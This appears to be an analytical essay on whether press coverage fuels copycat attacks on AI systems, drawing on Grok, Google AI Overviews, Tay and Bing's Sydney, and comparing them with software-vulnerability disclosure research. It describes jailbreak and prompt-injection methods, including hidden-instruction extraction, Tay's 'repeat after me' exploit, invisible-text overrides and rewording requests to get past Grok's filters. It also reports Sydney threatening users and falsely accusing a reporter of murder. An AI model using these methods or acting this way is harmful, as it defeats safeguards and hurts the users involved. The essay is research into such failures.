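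For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. At least a quarter of them asked for an image. Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok made over the same days, and 53% showed people in minimal clothing. The images were requested by 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each, though the true average is higher because the collection was incomplete. Still, that is too many users for the images to be the work of an obsessive few, unlike some of the copied prompts in the WildChat logs. Bouchaud did not divide the results by day, so we can't tell whether the sexualised share rose after Musk's posts.

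That share matters because the Times's fourteenfold figure is for all images, but we can set a lower limit on the rise in abusive ones. Even if every one of the 311,762 images from before Musk's posts had been a sexualised image of a woman, which is certainly an overestimate, the 1.8 million afterwards would be nearly six times as many. If the earlier share was 10%, the rise was almost sixtyfold.

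The date of the increase is less certain than its size. CCDH's total of 4.6 million images starts on December 29, and the Times's total of 4.4 million starts on December 31. If both collections were complete, Grok posted about 200,000 images on December 29 and 30, or 100,000 a day. That leaves about 112,000 for the seven days before, or 16,000 a day. Daily output would then have grown sixfold before Musk posted anything and a further fivefold afterwards. However, both totals are rounded, and a 5% difference in what the two collections captured would explain the whole gap between them. The early growth is plausible mainly because it agrees with what The Quint and Copyleaks saw at the time.

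A new feature is another possible cause of the early growth. Musk announced on December 24 that users could edit other people's images with Grok, according to Harrison Dupré, although The Independent's account of CCDH's report gives December 29. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) also connects the abuse to the new feature. An easier tool would have increased use even if nobody had seen a viral post. The capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January also filled social media with fake images, according to Indicator. X's head of product reported record engagement over four days that month without mentioning Grok's images. Neither general growth nor one news event is likely to explain a fourteenfold rise, but both would have added to the count.

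Musk's posts probably sped up the surge in image edits. They showed the feature to a very large audience, and because he owned X, users could reasonably take them as a sign that the site would not punish anyone for joining in. A critical newspaper article would be unlikely to have given that impression, so the case is strong evidence that a viral post can increase copying but much weaker evidence that press coverage does.

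### Whether the press added to it

Press coverage followed soon after Musk. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* dates Copyleaks' review to "earlier today", so it apparently also came out on December 31. Reuters published its investigation on January 2, and Fatimah's article for the German broadcaster DW followed on January 3. On January 5, AI Forensics released its data, and several outlets carried an interview with Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, about the images users had made of her. The Associated Press published Chan's (2026) *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* on January 6, and Bloomberg published Oh's figures on January 7.

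Most of this coverage came after the surge had started. The Times also charted the images by day, and the caption in a reprint, *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, gives the peak as nearly 600,000. Nine days at 600,000 would make 5.4 million images, and the actual total was at least 4.4 million, at most 1 million fewer. Even if that entire shortfall fell on December 31 and January 1, those two days had at least 200,000 images between them, about three times the earlier rate. The real figure was probably much higher, because this calculation assumes that every later day reached the peak, including January 8, when X's limits took effect.

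So the stories from January 2 onwards cannot have started the surge. They might have enlarged or prolonged it, but that effect can't be isolated from the published figures. The earliest stories appeared on the same day as Musk's posts, and from January 2 there was a new story or official announcement nearly every day, which left no quiet period for comparison. Daily figures would help only a little. If the number of images had jumped on January 3, the cause might have been Reuters' reporting, the French and Indian governments' complaints of the day before, or the trend's continued spread on X. Hourly figures, broken down by whether the requesters had used Grok before, would be more useful.

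X users can't have learned much from the articles, since the requests were already visible under thousands of photos. People who did not use X may have first learned of the feature from the articles, some of which quoted typical requests word for word. It is unknown how many of these readers then opened X to try it.

The order of events is clearer in two individual cases. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that after she protested on X about pictures users had made of her, many copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones. An influencer called BBJess, quoted in The Star, also said the posts got worse after she objected. In both cases the publicity came from the victim's own complaint, and the new requests targeted her. These are two women's accounts, and the requests might have multiplied anyway because the first pictures were already spreading. But they suggest that some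 of the copying was meant to punish the women, and people with that motive would have had little use for a forbidden picture of someone else.

Users also varied what they copied. The Quint describes requests for particular camera angles, body shapes and hairstyles, and Reddit users discussing how to reword requests that no longer worked. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) found that by January 6 X seemed to be limiting certain prompts, but that the abuse continued, often through indirect wording. Some earlier users did not want so many others joining in. On Telegram, one complained that too many people using Grok under women's posts would "destroy grok fakes" and that people should do it in private groups. Like the Discord users who asked others to keep jailbreaks off public platforms, this person expected publicity to stop the method from working.

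### Google's rocks, idioms and dictionary words

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and that appear above the ordinary search results. After Google introduced them to all US users in May 2024, people shared screenshots of absurd answers, including advice to use glue to stick cheese to pizza. One of the best known was the reply to "How many rocks should I eat?" Google explained in a blog post that month that hardly any serious web page deals with the question. The AI Overview had relied on a satirical article about it that a geological software company had republished.

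Google also wrote that "practically no one" had searched for the question before the screenshots went viral, and referred readers to Google Trends, its public tool for tracking interest in search terms. If that is right, the expected number of such searches was close to zero, as it was for requests for computer code on the car dealer's chatbot, and almost everyone who typed the question afterwards did so because of the publicity. This is much clearer evidence of copying than anything in the Grok data, but the size of the surge is unknown because Google did not publish the number of searches. Trends shows only relative interest, so readers can use it to date the peak but not to count the searches.

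Google reported a second kind of new traffic, "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". These were presumably variations, with people inventing their own questions in the hope of a funny answer. The company inferred the intention from the wording and gave no count here either. Intentions are also hard to judge for the copied searches, because some people who searched for the rocks question wanted to check whether the screenshot was real. Google encouraged this by advising anyone who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves.

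The advice was a response to faked screenshots, of which Google said there had been "a very large number". Some were obvious jokes. Others appeared to show dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, but Google said those AI Overviews never appeared. Google had an interest in blaming fakes. It also had the logs needed to tell which answers were real, but nobody outside the company could check them.

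Fake screenshots distort the evidence in two ways. They inflate any count of failures based on screenshots. They also prompt real searches that cannot reproduce the failure, which lowers the overall success rate, as clumsy attempts by newcomers do, even if the company has fixed nothing. Repeating a search is an imperfect test because answers change. When Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* repeated one of its own searches, Google cited entirely different sources. The Grok counts largely avoid this problem because the images came from Grok's own account, so researchers did not have to trust anyone's screenshot.

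Google defended the feature by saying it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. Because this figure counts unique queries, it barely changes when many people copy the same one. Suppose people search 7 million different queries once each, except for one with a harmful answer that goes viral and draws 100,000 searches. The violation rate is still one in 7 million unique queries, but about 1.4% of the answers people see are harmful.

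Google said it had made more than a dozen improvements, including better detection of nonsensical queries, and that it aimed to fix broad classes of queries instead of individual ones. In April 2025, users found that typing a made-up phrase followed by the word "meaning" could still produce a confident explanation. The most famous example was "you can't lick a badger twice", which the AI Overview interpreted as a saying about fooling someone a second time. Straight Arrow News tried "milk the thunder" and got an explanation citing a source that didn't contain the phrase.

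Not every invented phrase worked, but enough did that a reader could expect a success within a few tries. As with the names that stopped ChatGPT, the first report pointed to a class of failures, but this class wasn't limited to a fixed list. Users could keep inventing phrases indefinitely, and probably nobody had searched for them before. A company looking for a surge in any one phrase would have missed this activity, although it might have noticed more searches ending in "meaning".

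In May 2026, people who searched Google for "disregard" got an AI Overview that treated the word as a command and replied that it would ignore the previous prompt. This was a prompt injection, although most of the people who first caused it were presumably just looking for a definition. Futurism found similar answers for "cancel" and "ignore", and MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) added "stop" and "remember". One angry post about the loss of the dictionary received over 200,000 likes. On May 22, Google told Android Authority that a fix would come soon (*Google's AI Overviews are so confused*, 2026).

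Reporters tested the published word and then looked for others, as they had with the idioms. The headline of Sohail (2026), *Searching For The Term “disregard” Breaks Google Search, See For Yourself*, invited readers to do the same. Some readers surely did, though the coverage gives examples but no search figures. Google had also announced a redesign of its search box that Tuesday, so people may have been trying out the search engine for that reason.

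Even Google would have trouble counting copycats from searches for "disregard" alone, because people who want the word's definition type the same query every day. Searches for "stop" might be a better guide, since few English speakers need a definition of it.

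## Whether the attack or the coverage came first: Tay and Bing's Sydney

Nobody published a count of attacks in two of the most famous chatbot failures, but the order of events can still rule out some causes. In March 2016, users got Tay, Microsoft's experimental chatbot on Twitter, to post racist messages, and the company withdrew it within a day. In February 2023, the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, codenamed Sydney, argued with users and threatened some of them.

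Reporters often write about a chatbot because people are already attacking it. This reverse causation would make coverage and attacks rise together even if no reader ever tried an attack, so the headlines about Tay and Sydney are not enough evidence that coverage drew in the attackers.

Suppose users copy one another and attempts double every two hours, from 100 to 200 to 400. A newspaper then runs a story, and the next count is 800 attempts, but attempts were going to double anyway. We would have reason to suspect that the story added attempts only if the count had risen faster, say to 1,200. Coverage can also wrongly seem to have calmed people down if the story appears when the crowd is already getting bored and attempts fall afterwards.

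### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft designed Tay to chat like a young American woman on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* puts the first tweet at 8:14 am on Wednesday, March 23, without giving a time zone. The time is almost certainly Eastern, because *Microsoft created an AI bot and the internet gave it a crash* (2016), from the Nigerian technology site TechCabal, gives 1:14 pm, which is the same moment in Lagos.

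TechCrunch and Engadget announced Tay's launch, and BuzzFeed News had interviewed one of the chatbot's developers beforehand. According to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a scholarly article about how Twitter users saw Tay, coverage in the first hours remarked that the chatbot wasn't shy about being rude or taking sides. Some readers may have taken that as an invitation to bait it. But Tay had not yet failed, so readers who baited it after seeing these stories were not copying anyone.

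The organised baiting began at around 2 pm Eastern, when somebody posted about Tay on /pol/, a board for political provocation on the anonymous forum 4chan. The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots. A retrospective in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes the post as a call to flood Tay with racist and misogynistic messages, whereas Know Your Meme mentions only that it told the board Tay existed. Nobody seems to have established how the poster found Tay. It could have been through a news story about the launch or on Twitter itself.

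For the first few hours, 4chan users mostly sent Tay provocative messages to see what would happen. Judging by the timestamps on archived posts, the more effective method came nearly six hours after the first thread, at about 8 pm Eastern, when a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text if told to "repeat after me". Within about five minutes, somebody had posted instructions on 4chan. Tay stayed online for roughly four more hours.

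People on Twitter also learned by watching. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who joined in after noticing what others had made Tay do. The user first tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark and got a polite refusal, then succeeded with the repeating game. This was copycat probing in the strict sense, and it didn't depend on press coverage because users could learn the method from Tay's public replies.

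Reports from the time disagree about whether Tay also learned from the abuse. BuzzFeed News and Know Your Meme both describe Tay absorbing offensive language and reusing it. But in at least some of the supposed examples, Tay was only repeating what a user had told it to say, and the screenshots left out the command. A few examples were not repetitions. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay produced a sentence about Hitler that nobody had dictated, though it reads more like a clumsy recombination of words than something Tay learned from 4chan. If Tay did learn, early attacks made later ones more likely to succeed, and users who weren't attacking it could have received offensive replies. Even if someone had counted the offensive tweets, the total would then be a poor guide to the number of attempts.

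Microsoft appears to have noticed the trouble before the newspapers did. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) quotes two of Tay's tweets dated March 23 about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games. In one, Tay seemed to accept a user's case for Gamergate. In the other, it condemned Gamergate, and it sent nearly identical replies to other people. The Post suspected that Microsoft's staff had stepped in, although a filter added before the launch might have produced the same replies. Know Your Meme reports that the company deleted tweets during the day, while The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) dates the clean-up to the following morning.

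Tay signed off just after midnight, 16 hours after its first tweet. The Verge's article was online by 6:50 am Eastern on March 24, when its editors added a note about the deletions. The Washington Post followed at 10:08 am and Ingram (2016), in Fortune, at 11:07 am. By March 25 the German broadcaster DW had published *A racist machine* (2016). Readers of these stories could not have caused the abuse, because Tay had stopped answering before the stories came out.

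The Verge took one of its examples from The Guardian, which had published even earlier, so a story could conceivably have appeared on the evening of March 23. Readers would then have had only a few hours to see it and bait Tay on Twitter, and the 4chan thread would still have come first.

Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", and on March 25 it apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016), an article in the magazine Reason, disputed that the abuse was coordinated. We can't tell who was right from the surviving numbers. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, an average of 100 a minute. Even if each of the 315 replies on 4chan came from a different person, each of them would have had to send hundreds of messages to cause most of that traffic. But most of the tweets may have been harmless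 chat, and many people read 4chan without posting. Either way, the attack did not depend on press reports of the failure.

Microsoft's similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, is a rough comparison. It had 20 million registered users by 2016, and BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had seen nothing like the Tay episode there or in Japan. So a chatbot can become popular without provoking a mass attack. But Neff and Nagy point out that Chinese social networks are less public than Twitter. That would make successful attacks harder for other users to see and copy, but also harder for reporters to find.

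### The fifteen minutes of March 30

At first glance, Tay's accidental return a week later seems to provide the missing test of how coverage affects attacks, because the same chatbot was back on the same site after its failure had become widely known. According to Know Your Meme, Tay sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, or 280 a minute, nearly three times its average on launch day.

We can learn almost nothing about readers from that rise. Most of the tweets were one message, "You are too fast, please take a rest", which Fortune (2016) described Tay sending several times a second to itself and several other accounts. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that this was an automatic reply to anyone who wrote too often. Once Tay had sent it to its own account, each copy would have triggered another. If that's right, a single message could have produced the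 whole flood. A crowd of returning pranksters might also have set off the automatic reply, and we can't tell from the number of replies which of the two happened.

NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* reported that the message went to hundreds of Twitter accounts. These might have been people writing to Tay or accounts caught up in the loop. Tay also tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, and it is unclear whether a user prompted that. Microsoft said it had switched Tay on by mistake during testing, and soon made the account private.

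Tay still had a large audience when it returned, and its tweets filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. But those followers weren't necessarily attackers, and 15 minutes was hardly enough time for word of the return to spread. The lack of a new wave of racist tweets doesn't show that the attacks had stopped either, because Microsoft had been changing Tay in the meantime.

A better measure would be the number of public tweets that other people addressed to Tay. People could still tweet at the account after it went silent, so a count for March 24 to 30 would show how many readers of the news tried it anyway. Neff and Nagy collected tweets from March 23 to April 6, but their sample can't show how traffic rose or fell. They selected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, that commented on Tay's behaviour or personality, and sorted them by whether they portrayed Tay as a victim or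 a threat.

Some of the evidence is also gone. The Verge counted 96,000 tweets, and Tay posted another 4,200 when it returned, for a total of about 100,000. Neff and Nagy put the account at about 93,000 at the end of April, so some 7,000 tweets had disappeared, presumably because Microsoft deleted them. The deleted tweets must include many of the successful attacks. Attempts through Kik, GroupMe and Twitter's private messages were never public, except where people posted screenshots. Microsoft could probably have reconstructed much of this. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that the company blocked users who had provoked the offensive tweets, so it had at least a partial list of the attackers.

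### Bing's first ten days

The press had far more time to influence events with Bing's chatbot, which stayed online throughout. Microsoft opened it on February 7, 2023, to people admitted from a waiting list. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and could search the web before answering. Microsoft shaped its behaviour partly through hidden instructions placed before every conversation, which told the model to identify itself as Bing and not to disclose the name Sydney.

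| February 2023 | Event | Who was probing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, gets the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions | Researcher |
| 9 | Marvin von Hagen replicates the result and posts it on Twitter | Researcher |
| 10 | Business Insider reports Liu's discovery | |
| 13 | A Reddit user, mirobin, describes confronting the chatbot with an Ars Technica article about the attack | Reader |
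| 14 | Microsoft confirms that the instructions are genuine; Kevin Roose of The New York Times talks to the chatbot for two hours | Journalist |
| 15 | The chatbot tells Nathan Edwards, an editor at The Verge, that it spied on and murdered one of its developers | Journalist |
| 16 | The New York Times publishes Roose's conversation | |
| 17 | Microsoft restricts conversations | |

Liu and von Hagen were researchers in the loose sense that they wanted to know how the system worked and published what they found. Liu used what NIST calls a direct prompt injection. Von Hagen's replication took a day and came before Business Insider's report, so in the earliest case of copying we can date, one technically minded user copied another.

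The researchers' findings influenced the journalists. Early in the published transcript, Roose told the chatbot that he had read its codename on the internet, where people had described how they got it to reveal the name. He then took the conversation much further than they had, and the chatbot declared its love for him and insisted that he should leave his wife. So a journalist can also be a copycat, with a professional reason to look for a new variation and a much larger audience than most people who find one.

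Mirobin is the clearest example of a reader who used press coverage to provoke the chatbot. Mirobin got the idea from an article and had the chatbot read that same article. The attempt led Ars Technica to test the behaviour itself and publish a follow-up.

Beyond such individual stories, there seems to be no evidence of imitation. Microsoft did not publish how many people asked about Sydney, how many tried to repeat Liu's attack or how many started long, personal conversations after reading Roose. Users posted many screenshots of hostile replies, but the number of screenshots could have grown simply because Microsoft was still letting people in from the waiting list.

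Many of the screenshots didn't come from attacks. In one well-known exchange, a user asked about the new *Avatar* film, and the chatbot got its release date wrong and insisted that the year was still 2022. A person who posts an exchange like that has reported a fault without trying to cause one. A hostile reply from Bing was therefore much weaker evidence of a hostile user than a racist tweet from Tay, which usually meant that somebody had baited the bot.

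Sydney had apparently been hostile to users before almost anyone had heard of it. In November 2022, while Microsoft was testing an earlier version of the chatbot in India, a user posting as Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney on the company's support forum. In the exchange Gupta posted, the chatbot called attempts to report it useless and told the user, "You are alone and powerless". Reporters found the post only in late February 2023. If the post is genuine, the hostility did not require publicity or a crowd of attackers, although either could have made it more common.

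Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and lead it to answer in a tone the company had not intended. On February 17, the day after Roose's conversation was published, Microsoft capped the length of conversations and made the chatbot stop when users asked about its feelings. Readers who tried to repeat his conversation that weekend were using a version with these limits, so even Microsoft's logs would contain only about a day in which readers could imitate him under the same conditions.

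The restrictions also annoyed people who had come to like the persona. Some complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized" Sydney, and others looked for ways to bring it back. Cristiano Giardina built a website called Bring Sydney Back, which contained a message in text coloured to be invisible. When the chatbot read the page, the message overrode Microsoft's instructions and the persona returned. Publicity had helped create demand for the failure itself, which is unusual and did not happen with the bug that made ChatGPT crash on the name David Mayer.

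Prompts for reviving Sydney circulated among enthusiasts for about a year. Some became notorious in February 2024, when the press reported that the chatbot, by then called Copilot, had threatened users and encouraged suicide. Microsoft replied that people had deliberately bypassed its safety filters. As with DAN, the methods were older than the news stories. Some readers probably tried them, but again there are no published figures.

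### When the chatbot reads its own coverage

News coverage can affect a chatbot that searches the web even if the number of attacks stays the same. When a user asks a question, the system may run a search and add text from the results to the model's input. If the question is about the chatbot, those results can include articles about its failures.

Von Hagen's experience is the best-known example. On February 14, five days after publishing the hidden instructions, he asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It found his tweet, called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and said its rules mattered more than not harming him. The same question could not have produced that answer a week earlier, because the tweet did not yet exist.

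Mirobin's case differs slightly because the user chose the article and directed the chatbot to it. In a similar case, the chatbot brought up the Associated Press's earlier reporting on its mistakes in a conversation with one of the agency's reporters, and accused the reporter of a murder in the 1990s. In all three cases, the user knew about the coverage and had some interest in how the chatbot would respond. A user asking for a recipe would presumably not have triggered a search for articles about Sydney.

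It is harder to show that the articles made the chatbot hostile. It had been hostile in India without them, and its instructions forbade it to discuss the subject these users raised. A proper test would put the same questions to the chatbot many times, sometimes with the critical article, sometimes with an unrelated one and sometimes with no search results. No such test of the original Bing chatbot seems to have been published, and Microsoft has since retired that version. The examples show that the chatbot could retrieve its own coverage and respond to it, but not how often this happened or how much difference it made.

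Such an article can raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask a chatbot about its secret rules, and 2% of them, or 20 people, get a hostile reply. After a news story, 3,000 people a day ask, and 10% of them, or 300 people, get a hostile reply because the chatbot now finds the story. Hostile replies have risen fifteenfold, but attempts have only tripled. The remaining fivefold increase comes from the change in the chatbot's behaviour. A company that used the number of hostile replies to estimate how many people were asking would greatly overestimate it.

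The two effects would also fade at different speeds. Most people lose interest within days, but an article can stay in a search index for years. Someone who asks the chatbot about itself long afterwards may still cause it to retrieve the old story, even if they have never heard of it.

Developers can also end up training later models on news stories about a failure. In August 2024, a Twitter user showed that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, could imitate Sydney and produce a rant about Kevin Roose. Roose has said that language models treat him as a threat because of his reporting. The Llama example suggests that the model had learned something about the episode in training. But the user was trying to get that result, so it doesn't show that ordinary conversations would produce similar output.

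### What the press added

Bing provides the best evidence that people copied attacks from the press. Mirobin used a news article to carry out the attack, and Roose said he had read about earlier attempts online. The chatbot remained available for ten days while the stories became steadily more dramatic, from a leaked codename to a declaration of love. Asking a chatbot about its feelings takes no technical skill, so each story gave readers something easy to try, and it is very likely that some of them did. Reporters had the strongest incentive to find a stranger conversation than the last one, and they were among the most visible people trying. Even Tay's first attackers may have learned about the chatbot from coverage of its launch.

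Tay is the best example of the attack coming before the coverage. The 4chan thread, the instructions for the repeating game and the sign-off all came before the earliest report of the failure whose time is known. Bing's chatbot partly fits the same pattern, since Liu found the hidden instructions and von Hagen repeated the result before the first dated news report. If Gupta's post is genuine, the hostile replies came even earlier. In both cases, journalists collected most of their early examples from people who were already posting them.

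The conclusion about Tay is much stronger than the one about Bing, because coverage could not prompt attacks on a chatbot that was already offline. Press coverage did prompt some attempts on Bing, but we don't know whether it prompted dozens or hundreds of thousands. Roose's article probably had the largest effect because of its large audience, but Microsoft changed the chatbot so quickly that a surge hardly had time to develop.

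If Microsoft has kept the logs, it could still narrow down where users learned the name Sydney. Before February 8, hardly anyone outside the company and its early testers had a reason to call the chatbot that. Microsoft could count the conversations that used the name each day, leaving out references to the city, and divide by the number of people with access so that the rate would not rise merely because the waiting list got shorter. The rate would start close to zero. If it jumped on February 9, users had probably learned the name from Liu or von Hagen. If it stayed low until Business Insider's story on February 10 or Roose's on February 16, the press would be the likelier source.

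## What software vulnerabilities and suicide reporting show about publicity

The AI cases don't show how many attacks publicity adds, partly because there are few of them and partly because the companies don't share their logs. Researchers who study software vulnerabilities and suicide reporting have longer records and better comparisons.

In software security, public databases list hundreds of thousands of flaws, usually with the date each became public, and sensors on computers around the world record attacks whether or not journalists write about them. Developers fix some flaws before they become public and others only afterwards, so researchers can compare the two groups.

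Reverse causation, which makes Tay and Sydney so hard to interpret, is much less of a problem in the other field, research on how the media report suicide. Authorities count deaths regardless of what newspapers print, and the date of a celebrity's death has little to do with how many other people were already at risk that month.

### Flaws that attackers found first

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that is not yet public. To find such attacks, Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's antivirus products. They listed malicious files known to exploit publicly known flaws in Windows software, then searched old download records for the first appearance of each file. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

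They found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Attackers had been using them for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw. The number of new malicious files exploiting each flaw also grew, by 183 to 85,000 a day. Some of these files were probably the same attack repackaged, but Bilge and Dumitras thought the main reason for the growth was that other criminals had reused attacks that already worked, which is the software equivalent of copycat probing.

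Much of the size of the largest multiples comes from small starting numbers. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had been used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. For example, a rise from three attacked computers before disclosure to 300,000 afterwards would be 100,000-fold, while a rise from 100,000 to 300,000 would be only threefold.

Bilge and Dumitras also switched measures at disclosure, counting downloads of the malicious files before that date and antivirus detections after it. The switch can't explain a 100,000-fold rise, but it might explain a twofold one. The study also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, and some of the 18 flaws may have become public because somebody noticed growing attacks.

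The study is good evidence that attacks can multiply once a flaw known to only a few people becomes public. But it is a poor guide to the typical disclosure, because for all 18 flaws, someone already had a working attack and wanted to use it.

### Secret, published and patched flaws

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, avoided that selection by choosing 328 flaws at random from a public database. They counted attacks on 14 decoy computers during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Decoys have no legitimate users, so hardly any of their traffic is innocent. Because they had the recorded traffic, the researchers could match it to known attacks on flaws that were still secret at the time.

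They started from a simple model of attackers who want to make a profit. In their model,

attacks = N × m × κ × F

where N is the number of attackers, m is the share who know about the flaw, κ is the number of attacks each can launch, and F is the share of informed attackers for whom attacking pays. It pays if the expected gain, κρn(1 − θ), exceeds the cost, C₀ + cκ. Here n is the share of computers with the flaw, θ is the share of their owners who have installed the repair (the patch), and ρ is the gain from each success. C₀ is the cost of obtaining a working attack, and c is the cost of each use.

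Publishing a flaw raises m and lowers C₀, both of which increase attacks. A patch raises θ, which makes attacks less profitable. But it can also raise m and lower C₀, because attackers can compare the software before and after the patch to see what changed. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, so the researchers used data to find out.

Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws. Arora and colleagues compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day.

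The table behind this estimate seems to contain a sign error. It shows attacks on published flaws falling from 2.24 to 0.28 a day from one period to the next, but lists the change as a rise of 1.96. With the correct sign, the estimate drops to about 0.25, less than the standard error of 0.33 reported for the original figure. The matching estimate for patching an already public flaw, a fall of 0.48 attacks a day, shrinks to nearly zero.

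The paper's regressions don't rely on that table, but their results depend on whether they account for time. When Arora and colleagues compared each flaw with itself at different stages, both secret flaws and published flaws without a patch drew fewer attacks than patched ones. When they also controlled for the time since publication and since the patch, published flaws without a patch drew more attacks than patched ones. The second result is more believable because attacks change as a flaw ages, and most of the patched flaws had been public for years.

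A patch for a previously unknown flaw produced a spike in attacks, which then slowly declined. Attackers seem to have learned from patches, since the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when the flaw and its patch were published together, and 40 days when there was no patch.

The evidence that attacks spiked is stronger than the estimate of the spike's size. That estimate comes from fitted curves that predict up to tens of attacks per computer per day, although the observed averages were below one. The data also include only 44 attacked flaws, so a few unusual ones could have shaped the result.

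### Earlier attacks, but not more of them

Someone who finds a software flaw can make it public right away, called full or immediate disclosure, or tell the developer privately first. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared the two approaches in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They used 2.4 billion alerts recorded at 960 firms in 2006 and 2007 by intrusion detection systems, which watch a company's network for signs of attack.

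With full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. A firm that had not yet seen an attack on a flaw was also more likely to see its first one on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks that started sooner also ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis of 960 clients of a security company, found nearly the same pattern, with slightly fewer total attacks after immediate disclosure.

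In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham argued that attackers gave up sooner because full disclosure also led firms to protect themselves sooner. They therefore rejected the idea that limited disclosure must be better. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the attackers' behaviour, and attackers might also have moved on because a newer flaw had come out.

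Earlier detection could also explain part of the earlier start. Full disclosure gives details to the makers of detection systems as well as to attackers. If those makers can write detection rules sooner, alerts would start sooner even if attacks didn't. But this could hardly explain why the attacks also ended earlier.

Full disclosure made more difference when many other flaws were becoming public. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose these busy periods because defenders are overstretched.

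The findings of a 100,000-fold rise and of no change in total volume can both be right, because the researchers chose different flaws, made different comparisons and measured different outcomes.

| Study | Flaws | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras | 18 that attackers used before disclosure | Before and after disclosure | Up to 100,000 times as many attacks |
| Arora and colleagues | 328 chosen at random | Secret, published and patched | A spike when a patch reveals a secret flaw |
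| Ransbotham and Mitra | Flaws behind alerts at 960 clients | Immediate or delayed disclosure | Earlier attacks, slightly fewer in total |
| Mitra and Ransbotham | Flaws behind alerts at 960 firms | Full or limited disclosure | Earlier attacks on more firms, same total |

A hypothetical example shows how the results can be consistent. Suppose a secret flaw draws one attack a day. Full disclosure would raise this to 1,000 a day for 30 days, and limited disclosure would raise it to 500 a day for 60 days. Comparing the days before and after full disclosure shows a thousandfold rise. Comparing the two kinds of disclosure shows no difference in total volume, because each leads to 30,000 attacks. Averaging these attacks over hundreds of flaws that nobody attacks makes the effect of publication look small.

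Limited disclosure usually ends in publication too, so Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of making a flaw public. They had no group of flaws that stayed secret, so their result doesn't mean publicity is harmless. For an AI failure, their study is evidence about how and when to publish. Bilge and Dumitras come closer to the question of what happens when a jailbreak spreads beyond a small private group.

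### Surges that come before the disclosure

Attacks on software can also rise before a flaw becomes public. GreyNoise, a company that monitors hostile internet traffic, tracked 147.8 million sessions aimed at products from 18 network equipment makers over 103 days, from December 2025 to March 2026. It found 104 surges, and in 68 cases the targeted maker later disclosed a flaw, with a median gap of 11 days.

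GreyNoise matched surges in attacker activity to manufacturers, not to particular flaws. Large manufacturers disclose flaws so often that many surges would precede a disclosure by coincidence. SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures* reports that about half of the surges were followed by a disclosure within three weeks, 36% more than chance would produce. If the 36% is a relative increase, chance alone would account for about 39 of the 104 surges, only about 14 fewer than the 53 or so that GreyNoise observed.

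GreyNoise called the findings "hypotheses worth investigating". As Cybersecurity Dive pointed out, it also has an interest in the findings because it sells information about such surges. Even so, it is plausible that some attackers knew of the flaws early, perhaps by finding them independently or through inside information.

As with Tay, the news can't have caused a rise in attacks that began before it. AI researchers could produce a similar pattern by testing a jailbreak thousands of times before publishing a paper on it. The developer's logs would then show a surge that no reader of the paper had caused.

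### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

Attackers now often exploit flaws before a patch exists. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before the patch. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

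The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw a year before its patch and 50 flaws a day after theirs, the average is about −6 days. Outliers also had a large effect on Mandiant's average for 2023, which was 5 days without 15 outliers and 47 days with them, according to *The Vulnerability Curve Bent With the AI Curve* (Chaddha, 2026).

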